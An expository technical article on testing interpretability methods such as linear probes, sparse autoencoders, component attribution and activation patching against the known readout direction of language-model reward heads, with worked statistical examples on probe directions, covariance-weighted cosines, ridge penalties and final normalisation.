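# Using models with ground-truth readouts to validate probing and attribution methods

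## Why interpretability methods need models whose answer is known

Interpretability researchers try to work out what information a neural network's internal numbers carry and which of its parts produce a given output. Most of the networks they study are language models, which predict the next word of a text. Engineers choose the data and the procedure used to train these models, but not what the billions of resulting weights compute, so there is no design document that explains it. Researchers have built many tools for finding out, but checking whether those tools give right answers is harder than it looks.

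Probing and attribution methods always return a result. A probe, a small classifier fitted to a network's internal activity, gives a direction and an accuracy figure. An attribution map assigns every part of the network a share of the output. But in an ordinary language model, researchers can do little to check these results beyond judging whether they look sensible.

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averages the activations over each sentence, and fits a simple probe to the averages. The probe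 tells positive from negative reviews better than chance, even though the network has learned nothing. Presumably a random network still turns different words into different vectors, and enough of the difference between words like "awful" and "wonderful" remains in the activations for a probe to detect.

More elaborate tools have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a dictionary of features, on random networks. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were close to those for trained networks.

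*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers cannot easily measure whether a feature they have found really exists in the model, because they have no ground truth to compare it with. They rely instead on a probe's accuracy on fresh examples, or on how well an autoencoder reconstructs its input. Comparing methods does not settle the question either. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and no reference explanation exists to show which one is right.

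Researchers use two partial remedies. In a control task, they fit the same probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. They also run the whole method on randomised copies of the network and count how many copies score as well as the original. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just under 0.05. Both checks catch a method that finds structure where there is none, but they can't show that a method found the right structure in a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that several incompatible explanations of such a network may fit the same evidence equally well.

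To test an interpretability method, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning an answer about the network's internals that comes from somewhere other than that method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for falsifiable claims about a model's internals. It takes up an older complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that attention heatmaps and similar pictures build intuition without asserting anything that could turn out false. When the answer is known, a researcher can test even a heatmap by checking whether it puts its weight on the right parts.

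### The basic methods

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which transforms the vector at a single position. Each part computes something from the current vector and adds its output back in. After L layers the vector is therefore a plain sum:

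h_L = h_0 + (attn_1 + mlp_1) + … + (attn_L + mlp_L)

where h_0 is the vector for the token as it entered. In one mid-sized model that Nadaf (2026) examines in *reward-lens*, the vector has 4,096 entries and the network 32 layers, so the final vector is a sum of 65 pieces.

A single entry of this activation vector may not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions. They work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the projection of the activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

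Researchers use a **linear probe** to look for a direction that corresponds to a property they have already named. To test whether a model registers that a text is in French, for example, they run French and English sentences through the model, record the residual stream h at some layer, and fit weights W and an offset c so that W · h + c predicts the language. A variant that takes less compute skips the fitting and subtracts the average English activation from the average French one, which gives the difference-in-means direction.

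A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) starts without a named concept. It maps an activation h to a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = g(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here g is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values in f, which keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of W_dec. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in h, because networks seem to represent more features in a vector than it has entries. After training, a researcher might find a latent that is active almost only on French text.

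**Component attribution** splits a model's score for a word among the model's components. This is possible because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs, and the score is that vector multiplied by a fixed direction for the word. Given the prompt "The capital city of France is", multiplying each component's output by the direction for "Paris" shows how much, for example, the MLP in layer 20 adds to the score and the attention in layer 30 subtracts from it. This amount is the component's direct effect, which excludes any effect it has through later layers.

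**Activation patching** also measures that indirect part. The researcher runs the France prompt, then the same prompt with Italy in place of France, for which the model answers "Rome", and stores the activations from both. The researcher then reruns the France prompt, replacing one component's output with its output from the Italy run. If the score for "Paris" drops, the component carried information the answer depended on. Copying the component's output from the France run into the Italy run tests whether it is enough to bring "Paris" back. Later layers recompute everything from the altered value, so patching measures the total effect. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces the component's output with zero or with its average.

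### How a reward model is made

Companies that train chat models need a way to score millions of responses without asking a person about each. They use a reward model, and they make it out of a language model. The engineers take off the output layer, a large matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and put a single weight vector w_r in its place. This is the reward head. The reward for a response is then one number:

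r = w_r · h_final + b

where h_final is the residual stream at the last token of the response, after the last layer, and b is a constant.

Training uses pairs. For a prompt x, a judge has marked one response as preferred (y⁺) and another as rejected (y⁻). The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability that the judge prefers the first:

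P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),  with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for the pair is −log of this probability. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction raises the loss to 2.13. Training adjusts w_r, and normally the layers below it, to reduce the total loss.

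This loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so the constant b cancels and the absolute level of a score means nothing. The loss also has no term for concepts such as accuracy, politeness or length. The judge may have cared about any of these, but the training data record only which response won.

Reward models are useful for testing interpretability methods because anyone with the weights can read off w_r. This is a readout direction, meaning one that a later part of the network actually uses, and in most networks researchers can only guess at such directions. Two final states that differ only at right angles to w_r receive exactly the same score. Component attributions along w_r add up exactly to r, given some care over a normalisation step just before the head, which the next section discusses. Nadaf adds that reward models are also convenient in practice, because a preferred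 and a rejected response to the same prompt already form the kind of pair that activation patching requires.

An ordinary language model also has readable output directions, one for each of the 50,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary, but these are directions for words. A researcher who probes for deception, or for whether a statement is true, has no row of the output matrix to compare the probe with. The reward head is at least a direction for something like a judgement, though some reward models have more than one. ArmoRM, the other model in Nadaf's experiments, scores responses on 19 objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. The library uses the average of the 19 directions instead.

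### Four kinds of known answer

The reward head provides a known readout direction. Researchers have three other ways to know the answer in advance, each suited to different methods.

One kind of known answer is a feature dictionary. The researcher invents a set of directions, adds a few together at a time with random weights, and treats the results as activations. An SAE trained on this artificial data should recover the original directions, and the researcher can count how many it does. The experiment uses no language model, so it doesn't show how closely real activations resemble the artificial ones.

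Another kind of known answer is an algorithm. In the strictest version, someone writes the weights by hand or generates them with a compiler, so every step of the computation has a known place in the network. In a looser version, the network is trained to follow a known rule. *Pando* (2026), for example, builds its test models around a known decision tree. The tree specifies exactly what the model does, but a trained network may compute it internally in more than one way.

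The last is a known hidden variable. Suppose someone flips one of two bent coins and occasionally swaps them without saying so. A network that learns to predict the next flip as well as possible has to track the probability that each coin is in use. Bayes' rule gives that probability exactly after any sequence of flips, so a researcher can compute it and check whether a probe finds it inside the network.

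### Three claims a method can make

Even when the answer is known, a test needs a definite claim to check. Reports about a network's internals tend to conflate three different claims.

A probe's accuracy supports only the weakest claim, that the information is present. Even this claim may be wrong, because the probe may have learned some other feature that correlated with the intended one in the training examples, a point *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes from Levinstein and Herrmann. Format matters as well, since a linear probe would miss information that takes a good deal of further processing to extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view in such a form.

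A stronger claim is that a later part of the network uses the information. Networks carry much information that no later part uses, including leftovers from earlier processing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between carrying information and using it one of its five principles, and notes that neuroscientists encountered it first. Activity across much of a person's visual system reveals the category of an object they see, but activity in only some of those regions predicts how they will categorise it.

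The third claim is that changing the information changes the output. One way to test it is to delete a probe's direction w from the activation,

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether the model behaves differently. A change is evidence of use, provided the deletion took out nothing else. No change is much weaker evidence of disuse, since, as Barez and colleagues warn, a redundant copy elsewhere may have kept the behaviour going. A positive result also leaves open what the deleted thing was doing. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, the bird stops singing properly at once. When they destroy the region for good, the bird recovers. Hu and colleagues use the case to show that the size of an effect depends partly on how the rest of the system reacts.

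A reward model with only two entries in its final vector is enough to show that a probe can find information in an entry that the head does not use. Let the head's weights be w_r = (1, 0), let the second entry track the length of the response, and suppose that longer responses in the data tend to be better. A probe can then recover length perfectly from the second entry, and length also predicts the reward. But the head gives that entry a weight of zero, so changing it does not change the score.

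At the final layer, the second and third claims coincide because adding a vector v to h_final changes the reward by exactly w_r · v. They differ at earlier layers, where w_r alone doesn't predict an intervention's effect because later layers can transform, ignore or compensate for the information held there. In later sections, a direction is intervention-faithful if changing the activation along it changes the output as the known answer predicts.

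### What the reward head leaves open

The vector w_r is the direction the score uses, but knowing it doesn't tell us which human concept it represents. Training combines whatever helped predict the judges' choices into this single direction, and people attach labels such as "quality" or "helpfulness" afterwards. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about interpretability in general, where names for features, such as "borzoi detector", partly reflect the choices of whoever named them. A probe for honesty that points away from w_r may therefore still detect honesty well in a model whose score depends little on honesty. The mismatch is evidence against the probe only if someone had claimed that its direction was the one the score uses.

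w_r also does not show how the earlier layers computed h_final. Two networks could have the same reward head and produce the same final state for every response, yet compute that state differently. Testing a method meant to identify this computation therefore requires a network whose computation is already known.

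## What theory predicts when a probe is compared with a known direction

Researchers can test a linear probe on a reward model by fitting the probe to the final activations and computing the cosine between its direction and w_r. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The cosine alone does not show whether the probe is correct, because the common probing methods estimate different vectors. Some of them would have a low cosine with w_r even with unlimited data and no mistakes. Researchers therefore have to work out what cosine a correct probe would have before they interpret the result.

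### What each method aims at

Suppose the activations h follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the entries of h vary individually and together. The network computes a score s = w · h for each activation. A researcher labels each activation "high" if s is positive and "low" if s is negative, then fits a probe to the activations and labels without using w.

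In a Gaussian distribution, the average activation among those with a given score s is

E[h | s] = s · Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Whatever the score, this average lies along the vector Σw. The average over the whole high class is therefore a positive multiple of Σw, and the average over the low class is its mirror image. The difference between them is

δ = 2√(2/π) · Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

So the difference-in-means direction is Σw, not w, and collecting more data does not bring it any closer to w.

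Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects for the covariance. It uses the direction Σ_within⁻¹ δ, where Σ_within is the covariance of the activations around the average of their own class. With two equally large classes, Σ_within = Σ − ¼ δδᵀ. Multiplying this by w gives

Σ_within w = Σw − ¼ (δ · w) δ

Both terms on the right are multiples of δ, because δ is a multiple of Σw. Multiplying δ by the inverse of Σ_within therefore gives a multiple of w, so LDA finds the known direction exactly.

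Ordinary least-squares regression on the labels also finds w, because it multiplies Σ⁻¹ by the covariance between h and the label, which is again a multiple of Σw. Logistic regression, the most common probe, fits weights so that a sigmoid of W · h + c gives the probability of the label. With unlimited data it also finds w, because no other direction separates these two classes without error. But with a few thousand examples in a few thousand dimensions, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and the one logistic regression finds may differ noticeably from w.

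### An example with two entries

Let h have two independent entries with variances 1 and 0.01, so that Σ = diag(1, 0.01), and let w = (1, 1). The head weights both entries equally, but the second hardly varies, so nearly all the variation in scores comes from the first.

The table compares four directions with w. The score correlation is between a direction's score, u · h, and the true score, w · h. If that correlation is ρ, the two scores have the same sign for a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of the activations, which gives the accuracy column. The last column is the change in the true score after adding a unit vector in that direction.

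| Direction u | Cosine with w | Score correlation | Accuracy | Change in score per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), found by LDA | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.41 |
| (1, 0.01), found by difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.995 | 97% | 1.01 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 | 94% | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 53% | 1.00 |

The direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to w, yet it classifies 94% of activations correctly. Its second entry has the wrong sign, but the activations vary too little in that coordinate for this to cause many errors. The direction (0, 1) has the same cosine with w as the difference-in-means direction, to two decimals, but classifies barely better than chance. A probe's cosine with w therefore does not reliably indicate how well it classifies.

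The cosine does matter for interventions. A probe with direction (1, −1) would predict the score well, but a push along that direction doesn't change the score, because the first entry raises it and the second lowers it by the same amount. The difference-in-means direction doesn't have this problem, because a push along Σw changes the score in proportion to wᵀΣw, which is never negative. Adding δ to the activations of the low class raises their average score to that of the high class.

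In a real network the cosines can be much lower. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the variance of its 8,192-entry activations is concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions. As a rough model, suppose that 100 directions have equal variance, the rest have almost none, and w has equal weight on all 8,192. The difference-in-means direction then keeps only the 100 directions that vary, so its cosine with w is √(100/8192), or about 0.11. Its scores still have a correlation of almost 1 with those of w. A reward head may not spread its weight this evenly, but a researcher can check by reading w_r and estimating Σ from a sample of activations. The fair reference is Σw_r for a difference-in-means probe and w_r for LDA.

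### Decoder weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction when they began to train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) describes two vectors for every linear decoder. The weights, or filter, specify how to combine the measurements to extract a signal, and the activation pattern shows how strongly that signal appears in each measurement.

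Their simplest case has two recording channels. The first contains the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second contains only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who read these weights as a map of the brain would conclude that the signal is equally present in both channels, but it is present only in the first, so the pattern is (1, 0).

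In another of their examples, the channel without any class information gets the larger weight. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the LDA output, which uses weights proportional to (1, 2). The second channel gets twice the weight because it helps cancel noise in the first.

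Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern belonging to weights w is proportional to Σw, which equals the covariance between each measurement and the decoder's output. This is the same vector as the difference-in-means direction above. A researcher may interpret weights directly as a pattern when the channels are uncorrelated and those with nonzero weight have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues give only the first condition, which isn't quite enough, because the entries in the earlier example are uncorrelated but the weights are (1, 1) and the pattern is (1, 0.01).

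Whether a researcher needs the pattern or the weights depends on the purpose. In Haufe and colleagues' example, a surgeon who must avoid tissue involved in some function needs the pattern, while an engineer building a device to read a paralysed patient's intentions needs the weights. A reward head is a set of weights, the filter that the model applies to its final state, so in theory a researcher should compare it with a probe's weights or convert it into a pattern first.

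Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue for difference-in-means. Suppose a model represents the truth of a statement along a direction θ_t and an unrelated feature along θ_f, and the two directions are not at right angles. If the unrelated feature varies independently of truth, it averages out when the mean of the false statements is subtracted from the mean of the true ones, leaving θ_t. Logistic regression tilts away from θ_f to reduce interference, which improves classification but yields a direction other than θ_t.

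They use δ as the candidate direction for truth and Σ_within⁻¹ δ to classify new statements from the same distribution. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, they prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the second vector.

The argument is sound if the goal is to find the direction in which activations move when truth changes, but it doesn't show that later layers read truth along θ_t. To extract truth with as little error as possible, a later layer would need the tilted weights, for the same reason the probe does. So the argument gives no reason to prefer difference-in-means when the known answer is a readout direction.

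Marks and Tegmark also report that their difference-in-means directions work better than logistic regression in interventions. They fitted probes to statements about cities, then pushed a model's activations along each probe's direction while it judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

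Part of the gap in the smaller model may arise because the pushes differ in length as well as direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to move the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For difference-in-means, the push is the full vector δ. For a logistic probe, it is only the part of δ that lies along the probe's weights, so if the cosine between the two is 0.3, the push is 30% as long as δ.

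In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of vector against a known direction in image recognition. They put artificial concepts into images, for example by printing timestamps on some melanoma photographs and brightening some X-rays of hands. They defined the true direction as the change in the network's activations when the concept was added. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to this direction than the classifier weights were, while the weights separated the two groups of images better. Theory predicts that the pattern will be closer when the true direction is defined this way, and that the weights will be closer when the reference is a reward head's w_r.

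Pahde and colleagues also found that rescaling the features before fitting changed how well the classifier weights matched the true direction but made no difference to the pattern. Another practical advantage of the pattern is that it has no penalty to tune.

The distinction also affects what happens when a researcher deletes a direction. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues which implies that removing all linearly readable information about a two-way label by deleting a single direction requires deleting δ. In the two-entry example, deleting the readout direction w = (1, 1) sets every score to zero, so the head can no longer tell activations apart. But what remains lies along (1, −1), and a new probe would still recover the original labels with 94% accuracy. Deleting the pattern (1, 0.01) removes the information, leaving a remainder that has no correlation with the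 original score. The head still produces scores from this remainder, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 instead of 1.

### How far apart the two vectors are in language models

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured the gap between weights and patterns across 150 probes. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activation at each token. They then asked for an immediate answer to the same question and patched one saved activation into that run. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They fitted one logistic probe per task at each of three layers in each model to predict this label.

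The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. The probes worked, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA and 0.80 in Qwen at the layers the paper focuses on. (The AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) Two random vectors with about 4,000 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.23 is far from chance. But anyone who expected the two methods to agree would take it for a failure.

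The pattern and the difference between the class means had a median cosine of 0.99. Theory nearly guarantees this, because the two are exactly proportional for least-squares regression and a logistic probe behaves similarly. The labels came from patching, so there is no known direction here, and the measurement can't show which vector the model uses. But it shows that choosing between weights and patterns can matter more than anything else about the probe.

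The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two most dissimilar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, and 0.99 for the patterns. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found a larger gap in stability when it fitted directions to separate halves of its topics. For English text in one model, the cosine between the directions from the two halves was 0.86 for difference-in-means and 0.52 for probe weights. The study chose its layers without regard to the stability of the probe weights, which may have put the weights at a disadvantage. For Yoruba text in the same model, neither method gave a reproducible direction, with cosines of 0.11 for difference-in-means and −0.02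 for probe weights.

### The covariance-weighted cosine

Because the ordinary cosine counts every direction in activation space equally, it gives most of its attention to directions in which the activations barely move. The covariance-weighted cosine counts each direction according to how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This equals the score correlation in the table above. It is also called the Mahalanobis cosine, after a distance measure that uses the inverse of Σ. For probe directions, the weighting has to use Σ itself, because a probe's score depends on its weights multiplied by the activations.

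*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used this measure to predict how well a truthfulness probe trained on one dataset would work on another. For each pair of datasets, it compared the probe with a second probe trained on the target dataset. A linear fit explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test with 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, in three models and at several layers. The covariance-weighted cosine had an R² above 0.93 in every setting, while the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.06 on the general language tasks. A version of the weighted cosine that used only the variance of each entry had an R² of 0.002 on those same tasks, so the correlations between entries were essential.

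They also explain why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let z be the gap between the two class averages along a probe's direction, divided by the spread within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(z / √2)  and  cos_Σ ≈ z / √(4 + z²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula holds when the best possible probe separates the classes very well. Both quantities rise quickly near z = 0 and then level off in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line with a slope of about 0.56. At z = 2, for example, cos_Σ is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.92, while the straight line gives 0.90.

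Ying and colleagues found that the relationship weakened under other conditions. R² fell to 0.79 when they used a difference-in-means direction as the reference, and to 0.83 when they used within-class covariance instead of total covariance. In simulations, very unequal class sizes reduced it to 0.84, and heavily overlapping classes reduced it to 0.67. They tested only two-way classification. They also needed labelled data from the target task to compute the reference probe, and anyone with such data could measure the AUROC directly.

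That last limit doesn't apply to a reward model, where w_r is known and the researcher needs only a sample of activations to estimate Σ. But the result depends on the sample. The direction (1, −1) has a score correlation of 0.98 with w because the second entry hardly varies. On responses where both entries varied equally, the correlation would be 0. A probe with a high covariance-weighted cosine and a low ordinary one may therefore stop predicting the score when the data change. The measure also doesn't predict the effects of interventions, as the zero in the last column of the table shows. It tests only whether a probe predicts the score on a given distribution, the weakest of the three claims in the previous section.

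*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also weights by variance when it compares the parts of activation space that different attention heads read from and write to. Its reason is similar, since some of those parts contain little of the actual activity.

Software can also introduce an error into either measure. Many probing libraries first standardise the activations by dividing each entry by its standard deviation, so the resulting weights apply only to the standardised values. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) converts them back by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its entry, which leaves every score unchanged. In the two-entry example, a perfect probe on standardised data has weights (1, 0.1). Without the conversion, its cosine with w would be 0.77 instead of 1. A difference-in-means vector from standardised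 data must instead be multiplied by the standard deviations.

### Why unregularised regression inflates quiet directions

The derivations so far assume unlimited data. A probe that would recover w under that assumption can differ greatly from w when trained on a limited sample, and the errors are largest in the directions where the activations vary least.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens in ridge regression, which is least-squares regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They describe the activations by their principal components, a set of directions at right angles to one another along which the activations are uncorrelated. Since the components are uncorrelated, the fit splits into a separate problem for each, and the weight on a component is

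weight = cov / (variance + λ/n)

Here cov is the sample covariance between that component and the target, variance is the component's variance, and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the weight is cov divided by variance.

A component unrelated to the target still has a covariance with it that is not exactly zero in a finite sample. If the component has standard deviation σ_v and the target has standard deviation σ_f, this chance covariance is typically about σ_v σ_f / √n. Without a penalty, the component's weight is the covariance divided by the variance σ_v², or about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. With a penalty, the weight is at most about σ_v σ_f √n / λ, which shrinks along with σ_v.

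A numerical example illustrates how much this can distort a direction. Suppose the target equals one loud component, with standard deviation 1, plus noise of the same size that the activations don't explain. Add 1,000 quiet components with standard deviation 0.01 that are unrelated to the target, and fit the probe to 8,000 examples. Without a penalty, the loud component gets a weight of about 1, and the quiet components get weights that are typically about 1.1 in magnitude. The cosine between the probe and the correct direction is then about 0.03, but the probe's score correlates with the loud component at about 0.94 because the quiet components hardly vary. With a penalty of λ = 100, the quiet weights fall to about 0.009 and the cosine rises to 0.96.

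The probe would lose some accuracy on new examples here, but far less than the error in its direction would suggest. Emneby and colleagues add that a quiet component the network doesn't use may still have a small, real covariance with the target, which would persist in new data. In their experiments, unregularised probes predicted their targets well in the data used to fit them but had almost no effect in interventions.

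A reward model has one case without this noise. If the probe predicts the reward itself from h, the activations that the reward head multiplies, its target is an exact linear function of h. Unregularised regression then recovers w_r exactly, even along directions in which the activations vary little, provided that the examples outnumber the dimensions and the activations vary in every direction. This case is a good test of the code. The noise returns when the researcher replaces the reward with a high or low label, or with a human rating of something like honesty.

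Increasing the ridge penalty λ also moves the probe's weights from the readout direction w toward the activation pattern Σw. When λ is large, the weights are nearly proportional to the covariances alone, which form the vector Σw for a target w · h. In the two-entry example, the weights are (1, 1) with no penalty, (0.99, 0.50) when λ/n is 0.01, and (0.91, 0.09) when it is 0.1. The head weights both entries equally, but a moderate penalty nearly removes the second from the probe.

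So the penalty helps if the head doesn't use quiet directions and hurts if it does, and we can't tell which is true from the labels alone. Emneby and colleagues claim only to prove that unregularised regression is prone to a particular error, not that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses. Their proof also covers only numerical targets, whereas most probes in practice are logistic. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, had given a similar warning about brain recordings, where the weights depend on the penalty as well as the data, and a fit may give weight to only one of two equally informative measurements.

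### What the final normalisation changes

Most current language models rescale the residual stream just before the output layer, and reward models built from them inherit this step. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the typical size of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h),  with rms(h) = √(mean of h_i²)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (In practice the formula also has a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Substituting this into the reward gives

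r = w_r · norm(h) + b = (g ⊙ w_r) · h / rms(h) + b

After the normalisation, the readout direction is w_r, and everything said about the final state applies exactly. Before the normalisation, the direction is g ⊙ w_r, and its effect is scaled by 1/rms(h), which differs between responses. Researchers often save activations from before this step, so they can easily compare a probe with the wrong vector. If w_r = (1, 1) and the gains are (2, 0.5), the direction before the normalisation is (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.86 with w_r. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the average of the state's entries, so the direction before it is g ⊙ w_r minus the average of its entries.

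Because the scale varies with h, moving h at right angles to g ⊙ w_r can still change the reward. For example, let g ⊙ w_r = (1, 0) and b = 0. The state (2, 0) has an rms of 1.41 and gets a reward of 1.41. The state (2, 4) has the same first entry but an rms of 3.16, so its reward is 0.63. Doubling a state does not change its reward. For a small change to h, the direction that raises the reward fastest is g ⊙ w_r minus its component along h, so it depends on h.

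The scale also affects the labels for a probe. Because rms(h) is always positive, r − b has the same sign as (g ⊙ w_r) · h, so a linear probe can exactly match labels thresholded at r = b. At any other threshold, such as the median reward, the boundary before normalisation depends on rms(h) and is no longer flat, so even the best linear probe would misclassify some responses.

Component attribution can treat the scale, rms(h), as fixed. The researcher computes it once from the complete vector, divides each component's output by it, and takes the dot product with g ⊙ w_r. The resulting contributions add up exactly to r − b. They don't exactly predict the effect of removing a component, because removing it would also change rms(h).

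### Before the last layer

At earlier layers, the reward is a nonlinear function of the activation, so there is no single readout direction to compare a probe with. The closest equivalent to w_r is the gradient, which varies by input and gives the change in reward for a small change in each entry of the activation.

Suppose an earlier activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers turn them into the reward r = h₁ + h₁h₂. The gradient is (1 + h₂, h₁). At the activation (1, 0) it is (1, 1), so raising either entry raises the reward. At (1, −1) it is (0, 1), so a small change to the first entry does not change the reward. Comparing a probe with the gradient would therefore give different results at these two points.

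For Gaussian activations, the covariance between h and r equals Σ times the gradient averaged over inputs (Stein's lemma). Unregularised regression of the reward on an earlier layer's activations therefore estimates this average gradient, just as it estimates the readout direction in the final layer. Difference-in-means and heavily penalised regression have no such simple target at an earlier layer if the labels come from a threshold, although regression on the reward itself with a very large penalty still gives Σ times the average gradient.

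But an entry can affect the reward even when its average gradient is zero. If the two entries in the example are independent and centred on zero, the average gradient is (1, 0), and a regression probe would give the second entry no weight. Yet changing the second entry changes the reward whenever the first is not zero, raising it for some responses and lowering it for others. A researcher has to intervene on individual responses to detect this.

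## Reward heads as a test of attribution

The reward head is a known vector, so a researcher can compute each component's direct contribution to the score exactly and compare it with an attribution method's results.

In April 2026 Nadaf applied the reward-lens library to two open reward models with 32 layers each. The head of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is a single weight vector, while ArmoRM has the 19-objective head mentioned earlier. The test data were about 695 response pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

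### Where the preference appears

Researchers who study ordinary language models often use the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate state by the output matrix to see which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Nadaf's reward lens does the same with w_r. For a preferred response (+) and a rejected one (−), it computes the gap after each layer ℓ:

Δ_ℓ = w_r · (h_ℓ⁺ − h_ℓ⁻)

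Nadaf defines the depth of a preference as the first layer where this gap has the same sign as its final value and reaches at least half its size, as a fraction of all the layers.

On Skywork, the average depth was between 0.90 and 0.93 for all four qualities, so the gap usually appeared around layer 29 of 32. On ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 0.64 for correctness to 0.78 for safety, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf interprets Skywork's result as a sign of a single preference mechanism that forms near the output, and ArmoRM's as a consequence of its many objectives.

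The lens shows only when the gap appears along w_r. A model could represent the difference between a right and a wrong answer by layer 15, in a direction orthogonal to w_r, and copy it onto w_r in layer 29. The lens would then give a depth of about 0.9. So the Skywork result is good evidence about when the preference appears along w_r, but weak evidence about when the model first computes it.

ArmoRM's figures are harder to interpret because the library projects onto the average of the 19 directions, which is not the true readout direction. If the final gap along this average is small compared with the fluctuations between layers, the gap will often pass the halfway mark early by chance, which would also produce low and variable depths.

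### Splitting the score into terms

For component attribution, the library takes each component's output a_i at the last token and computes

c_i = w_r · (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

This gives one term for each of the 65 pieces of the final state, and a positive term favours the preferred response. The formula above omits the gains g and the scale rms(h) from the final normalisation, which the previous section showed are needed for exact terms. Its terms therefore add up to the difference in reward only if the code has already included g and rms(h).

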